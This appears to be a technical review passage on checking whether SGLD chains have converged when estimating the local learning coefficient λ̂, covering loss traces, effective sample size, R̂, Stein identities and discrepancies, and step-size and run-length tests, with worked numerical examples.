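When Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of a ReLU network, λ̂ stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude, but they had compensated for the rescaling with a preconditioner set by hand from the known factor. Without it, the required step size would have been prohibitively small, so the test does not show that estimates from ordinary SGLD are invariant to rescaling, as λ is.

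In an informal experiment from 2023, λ̂ grew linearly with the prime p in networks that had learned a general rule for adding two numbers modulo p, and roughly quadratically in networks that had to memorize a random operation. Theory predicts both patterns for idealized networks, although the slope for modular addition was about twice the theoretical value for the simplest solution. λ̂ therefore still separated generalization from memorization. But a count of curved directions might scale in the same way, so the result supports using λ̂ for comparisons more than it supports the claim that λ̂ measures the learning coefficient λ.

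The same experiment tracked λ̂ during training, before the networks had reached a minimum. The results were most stable when the chain could move only at right angles to the starting gradient. The linear example would suggest this, because the restriction removes the slope's direct contribution. Slope also matters in the MNIST experiment, where the corrected variance fell early in training and rose later in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization width. After Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20. A trend that persists after a change of scale may therefore not come from curvature or λ.

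A 2026 experiment challenges the stronger claim that changes in λ̂ show when a network forms a new circuit. It used a toy model of superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has dimensions. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs with identical settings had a clean jump in the rank of the weight matrix. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at random points of the same run. But λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training when the data was less sparse and no superposition occurred.

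This is a good reason not to infer a new circuit from a change in λ̂ alone, and not to rely on a single training run. It is weaker evidence about whether λ̂ is accurate, since λ itself can change without a recognizable circuit forming. The comparison between sparsity levels also does not meet the condition for reliable rankings, because changing the data changes the loss and therefore its Hessian spectrum.

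## How can one tell whether a chain has converged?

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of check. Convergence diagnostics test whether a chain has settled into some stationary distribution, and bias diagnostics test whether that distribution is the target π. SGLD with a fixed step size needs both, because it settles into a distribution other than π. When the goal is to estimate λ, a failed check does not always mean a wrong estimate, because a chain can be far from equilibrium in many thousands of exactly flat directions without affecting λ̂.

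Suppose a quadratic loss has 10,000 directions of curvature 1 and 1,000 slow directions of curvature 0.0005, with nβ = 72,382 and γ = 1. Exact samples from π give λ̂ = 5,487. A chain that starts at w* and takes 50,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁸, as in the million-parameter runs of Lau and colleagues, ends at about 5,043 even with exact gradients, because the slow directions have barely begun to spread.

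### The loss trace

A loss trace plots the recorded loss against the step number. It needs no extra computation, and it shows overflow, a large early rise or a sudden drop into a lower basin. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the run until the trace stops rising, and averaging only the losses after that point.

In the example, the slow directions raise the estimate by only 4 during the last 5,000 steps. The ordinary fluctuations are much larger, since nβL_n has a standard deviation of about √λ, or 71. The trace therefore looks flat even though the estimate is still 444 too low.

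Recording the loss on minibatches makes the rise even harder to see. If the loss is half the squared error and the label noise has variance 1, a batch of 500 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2,300, in units of λ̂, to each recorded value. When the batches come from one fixed shuffle of the data, averaging the trace over complete passes removes most of this noise.

### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

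Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so K samples carry less information than K independent ones. If ρ_k is the correlation between values recorded k steps apart, the effective sample size is

K/(1 + 2Σρ_k).

In the example, the correlation between the loss and its earlier values decays over about 280 steps. The last 5,000 steps are therefore equivalent to about 9 independent samples, and the random error in λ̂ is about 71/√9, or 24. The calculation requires only the trace, but the losses must be recorded with little noise. With the minibatch noise above, neighbouring values look almost uncorrelated, and the formula gives an effective sample size close to 5,000.

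Effective sample size measures random error but not bias. Nemeth and Fearnhead ran 10,000 Langevin steps on a two-dimensional Gaussian at step sizes from 0.001 to 1. The effective sample size was highest at a step size of 1, where the ULA formula gives a variance one third too large in the narrower direction. A Stein discrepancy, which measures distance from the target distribution, was lowest at 0.1.

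In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) applied these diagnostics to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks with one to three layers of 10 units. HMC gives the parameters momentum and usually corrects its errors with an accept–reject test. At temperatures between 0.05 and 1, the effective sample size was at least 1,800 out of 2,500. At lower temperatures it fell to about 189 for the three-layer network. Standard estimates of λ use a higher temperature, about 14 for a million examples, which puts them on the easier side of this range, but they also involve far larger networks.

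### Comparing several chains

The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, R̂, compares chains with one another. Record some quantity over K steps in each chain, and let s² be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chain means. Then

R̂ = √((K − 1)/K + B/s²).

If all the chains have explored the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. Users commonly accept values below 1.1 or 1.01. Running several chains multiplies the computation, but they can run in parallel.

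When every chain starts at w*, R̂ computed on the loss does not detect a shortfall that all the chains share. In the example, each chain gives an estimate of about 5,043, with a random error of 24. Over the last 5,000 steps R̂ is about 1.06, which is below the looser threshold, and a longer recording window would bring it closer to 1.

R̂ has the opposite fault when computed on the weights. Each chain diffuses away from w* like Brownian motion in directions where the loss has had little effect so far. Over the last 10% of the run, the distance between chains is much larger than the distance each chain moves, so R̂ is about 7.5. This happens both in the 1,000 slow directions, which matter for λ̂, and in exactly flat directions, which do not. A single weight usually combines many directions, and the flattest ones dominate its variance. A large R̂ for individual weights is therefore normal in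 a degenerate network, even when λ̂ is accurate.

Standard practice is to start the chains from points more spread out than the target. Fearnhead and colleagues show how this can still fail, using an equal mixture of two well-separated Gaussians as the target. In one set of runs, all three chains happened to start near the same component, and R̂ fell below both thresholds even though no chain had visited the other component. This failure is harmless when estimating a local learning coefficient, but the starting points still need to be spread out within the basin.

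In the example, chains that start with twice the target variance in the slow directions end at about 5,930, compared with 5,043 for chains that start at w*. The gap shows that neither set has converged, and the correct value lies between them. It is safer to spread the starting points by moving w* only along Hessian eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, checking that the loss stays low, than by adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction. Noise wide enough for the slow directions would raise the loss by about 270 through the stiff ones and push most networks out of the basin.

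### Agreement in predictions

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports the largest test of this kind on neural networks. Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains on a ResNet-20 image classifier, with more than 70,000 full-gradient steps per sample. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. R̂ was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. Izmailov and colleagues argue that predictions are what matters to users, and conclude that a single chain can explore connected regions containing many different functions.

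In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq objects that chains can agree in their predictions while sampling basins in the wrong proportions, because the posterior is a distribution over weights and many weight settings give the same function. Bushnaq suspects that the chains spent too little time in large basins.

The objection is correct about what the diagnostic can establish, but the paper's results do not show that large basins were under-sampled. Bushnaq was also trying to explain why the HMC networks generalized worse than networks trained by SGD, which Izmailov and colleagues report only for corrupted images. HMC did better on clean test data. In any case, agreement in predictions is weak evidence that a chain has converged well enough to estimate λ, because λ depends on volume in weight space.

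Chains can differ harmlessly in their weights, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) therefore computes R̂ on the unnormalized posterior density, which these swaps don't change. But if all chains start at w*, R̂ on the density has the same weakness as R̂ on the loss. The paper also avoids judging a sampler by test likelihood, citing evidence that test likelihood is a poor measure of the error in the posterior.

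### Identities that exact samples satisfy

Comparing chains with one another cannot show that they have the right distribution. For that, one needs quantities whose average under π is known in advance. Integration by parts supplies them. For a smooth vector field g that does not grow too fast,

E[∇·g(w) + g(w)·∇log π(w)] = 0,

because multiplying the bracket by π gives the divergence of πg, whose integral over the whole space is zero.

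Choosing a constant g shows that the average gradient of log π is zero. This is a weak test, because any distribution symmetric about a symmetric minimum passes it, however wide or narrow. Choosing g(w) = w − w* gives a better one. Its divergence is the number of parameters d, so

E[(w − w*)·(nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*))] = d.

For a unit vector v, choosing g(w) = v(v·(w − w*)) gives a version for a single direction:

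E[(v·(w − w*)) (v·(nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)))] = 1.

The identities also hold when the minimum is degenerate. For the loss x⁴, the single-direction version becomes 4nβE[x⁴] + γE[x²] = 1, and in a flat direction it is γE[x²] = 1. In both cases, a left-hand side below 1 means that the chain has not spread far enough, and one above 1 means that it has spread too far. The gradient term also distinguishes a quartic direction from a flat one, which the Hessian at w* cannot do because it is zero along both.

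A chain can give the correct value without having converged. The value is a sum over all directions, so an excess in some can offset a shortfall in others. Even a single direction can have the right value but the wrong distribution.

Dividing the parameter-count identity by d gives the configurational temperature, which should equal the sampler's nominal temperature. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) computes it separately for each weight matrix and bias vector, following Wenzel and colleagues. Samplers with momentum also have a kinetic temperature, computed from the average squared momentum. In the paper's experiments, the kinetic estimates generally agreed with the nominal temperature, while the configurational ones were noisier and sometimes negative. However, the kinetic temperature tests only the momentum, which can reach equilibrium long before the weights do. SGLD has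 no momentum, so only the configurational temperature applies.

### Which gradients the identities need

A minibatch gradient can replace the full gradient if its error averages to zero at the recorded position, which requires choosing the batch independently of how the chain got there. The batch that just moved the chain does not meet this condition. If its gradient was too large in some direction, the chain moved too far the opposite way, so the position and the gradient error are negatively correlated. With the minibatch settings used throughout (a million examples, b = 500, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸), the identity for a direction of curvature 1 and C = 1 should give 1.13, reflecting the 13% excess variance. Reusing the last batch lowers the value to 0.87, so the chain appears too narrow instead of too wide.

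The diagnostic can use the gradient for the next step if the sampler draws a fresh batch every time. But Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and reuse the same sequence of batches. With a million examples, each batch is reused after 2,000 steps, when its last use still affects the chain in slow directions. The batches within a pass also depend on one another, because they do not overlap. Drawing a separate random batch for the diagnostic avoids both problems.

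Minibatch noise makes checks of the identities less precise. With 10,000 directions of curvature 1 and a batch size of 500, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,200 around a value near 10,000, so averaging 100 recorded states reduces the noise to about 1% of that value. The term for a single direction has a standard deviation of 12 around a value near 1, so measuring it to within 0.05 takes about 60,000 states. Pooling directions with similar curvature is more practical.

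A related equation separates an unfinished chain from a biased one. Write g_k for the gradient of U that SGLD uses at step k, including any minibatch error. Squaring the update and averaging gives

E‖w_{k+1} − w*‖² − E‖w_k − w*‖² = ε (d + (ε/4)E‖g_k‖² − E[(w_k − w*)·g_k]).

Once the chain has settled, its mean squared distance from w* stops changing, and (w_k − w*)·g_k averages d + (ε/4)E‖g_k‖². If a new minibatch is drawn independently at each step, the excess over d measures the bias from finite step size and minibatch noise. Yaida derived similar relations for ordinary SGD in 2018.

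The squared distance from w* keeps growing until the chain settles. When the bias is small, the growth per unit of diffusion time roughly equals the number of directions that have not yet reached equilibrium. In the example, the rate is about 910 because the 1,000 slow directions are only slightly constrained. This check needs no gradients. But in the 10-layer linear network described earlier, the rate would be about 860,000, almost entirely from flat directions that do not affect λ̂.

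### Stein discrepancies

One can also test many choices of g at once. A Stein discrepancy is the largest violation of the integration-by-parts identity over a whole class of vector fields. Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, use a class for which the maximum has a formula. Let s(w) = ∇log π(w), and let k be a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. For K samples, the squared kernel Stein discrepancy is the average over all pairs of

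s(w)·s(w′) k + s(w)·∇_{w′}k + s(w′)·∇_w k + ∇_w·∇_{w′}k.

The formula needs gradients but not the normalizing constant of π, and the computation grows as K². In three or more dimensions, the choice of kernel matters. Nemeth and Fearnhead warn that with a Gaussian kernel the discrepancy can go to zero even when the samples do not converge to π. They recommend the kernel (c² + ‖w − w′‖²)^q with q between −1 and 0. With that kernel, a discrepancy that tends to zero guarantees convergence if ∇log π is Lipschitz and pulls inward far from the origin. The loss x⁴ violates the Lipschitz condition.

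Gorham, Raj and Mackey (2020), in *Stochastic Stein Discrepancies*, replace the full gradients with minibatch gradients and draw an independent batch for every sample point. If all the points shared one batch, the discrepancy would test convergence to the posterior for that batch instead of the whole dataset. Under growth conditions on the minibatch gradients, they prove that the stochastic version detects both convergence and non-convergence with probability 1. This guarantee holds for any batch size, so *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) treats the stochastic version as a separate discrepancy rather than an approximation to the full one.

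These guarantees concern the limit of infinitely many samples. To see what a finite number can detect, suppose the samples come from a smooth density μ. As K grows, the squared discrepancy approaches

E[k(w, w′) δ(w)·δ(w′)], where δ = ∇log(μ/π)

and w and w′ are independent draws from μ. Like the relative Fisher information, this is almost zero if μ covers only one of several separate modes but has the right shape there. Fearnhead and colleagues found that on their two-component mixture the discrepancy at first kept falling for chains stuck in one component, and levelled off only after many more samples. They describe this as blindness to mixing proportions, which is again harmless for a local estimate.

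High dimension is a more serious problem for λ̂. If 10,000 directions of curvature 1 have a variance 13% too large, and the kernel is (1 + ‖w − w′‖²)^(−1/2), the excess contributes about 120 to the squared discrepancy. The terms that pair each sample with itself contribute about 8 × 10⁸/K, so the two are equal only when K is about 7 million. Minibatch gradients from batches of 500 make these self-paired terms about 130 times larger. With a full gradient, the parameter-count identity can reveal the same excess from a single sample, because its value is about 11,300 instead of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 160. Fearnhead and colleagues recommend rescaling each coordinate by its typical spread before computing the discrepancy, but this does not isolate flat directions that involve many weights.

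### Changing the step size and the run length

The most direct test is to run the chain again with different settings. Halving the step size while doubling the number of steps keeps the diffusion time fixed, so any change in λ̂ beyond random error comes from the finite step size or minibatch noise. Doubling the number of steps at the same step size doubles the diffusion time, so λ̂ will shift if the chain had not finished mixing. Halving the step size without adding steps would mix the two effects, making them hard to tell apart.

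The table shows both tests on the loss x²/2 + y⁴, with a third parameter z that does not affect the loss. The chain starts at the minimum with γ = 1 and uses the minibatch settings above, with C = 1 for x and negligible gradient noise for y and z. The original run takes 50,000 steps. The values describe the chain's distribution at the end of each run.

| Quantity | Exact samples | Original run | Half the step, same diffusion time | Same step, twice the diffusion time |
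|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of x to λ̂ | 0.500 | 0.566 | 0.533 | 0.566 |
| Contribution of y to λ̂ | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.249 |
| Contribution of z to λ̂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **λ̂** | **0.750** | **0.794** | **0.761** | **0.815** |
| Identity for x | 1 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Identity for y | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Identity for z | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

In the original run the two errors have opposite signs, so λ̂ is closer to the true value than the contribution of x alone would suggest. Each test changes only one of the errors. Making both changes together gives λ̂ = 0.782. The bias is nearly proportional to ε, so subtracting 0.815 from twice 0.782 removes most of it and gives 0.749. The identity for z stays far below 1 in every run, but λ̂ does not depend on z.

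Doubling the batch size at a fixed step size separates finite-step error from minibatch noise, because it halves only the minibatch part. Here it would also lower the contribution of x to 0.533. Checking the finite-step part alone takes less computation with the acceptance probability described earlier.

Running the original chain and both variations takes five times as much computation as running the original alone. To be detectable, the changes also have to exceed the random error, which is about 24 per run in the 11,000-direction example. The difference between the coarse and fine chains is less noisy if both are driven by the same Brownian motion, with each large step using the sum of the noise from two small steps.

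Doubling the diffusion time once may not be enough to tell whether a chain has converged. In the 11,000-direction example, successive doublings give estimates of 5,043, 5,083, 5,151, 5,255 and 5,377. The first doubling adds less than 1%, which is easy to dismiss, but the estimate is still 8% below its final value. The increases also grow over the first few doublings. This is a clear sign that slow directions are still contributing, because a converged chain would show no systematic increase.

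### Entropy production and automatic tuning

At equilibrium, the Langevin diffusion is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Minibatch noise can break this symmetry. Zhu, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics*, measure the asymmetry by the entropy production rate, which is the KL divergence per unit time between the forward and reversed paths. They train neural networks on recorded trajectories to learn the stationary density and split the drift into reversible and irreversible parts, then obtain the entropy production rate from the irreversible part. When they applied the method to SGLD, both this rate and the sampling error fell as the batch size grew and then levelled off, so they suggest using entropy production as a diagnostic.

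The entropy production rate can be zero even when the chain is biased. On a quadratic loss where the gradient covariance equals the Hessian, each eigenvector direction behaves as a separate, reversible one-dimensional process. The rate is therefore zero even when minibatch noise makes λ̂ 13% too high. The diagnostic responds to noise that drives the chain in loops, but not to noise that only widens its distribution. Learning the dynamics from trajectories would also be difficult with millions of parameters.

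*HyperMC* (Tan and Jiao, 2026) uses the kernel Stein discrepancy to choose the step size and batch size automatically. The algorithm tries many settings for a short time, keeps the third of them with the lowest discrepancy, runs those for three times as long, and repeats. Short trials can favour large steps, which explore faster at first, so the algorithm also runs schedules that start with fewer settings and longer trials. A second version starts with an evenly spaced grid and refines the best few settings, which makes the choice more reproducible. Tan and Jiao prove that the procedure selects a nearly optimal candidate with high probability if the discrepancy estimates are accurate enough. In tests on logistic regression, matrix factorization and Bayesian neural networks, the method improved either the posterior approximation or the calibration of the predictions compared with earlier tuning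 methods.

For λ̂, the requirement that is hard to meet is accurate discrepancies, given how many samples the 10,000-direction calculation needed to detect a 13% error. Even the best candidate may be too biased or too short, so a user would need to repeat the step-halving and time-doubling tests on the setting the algorithm selects.
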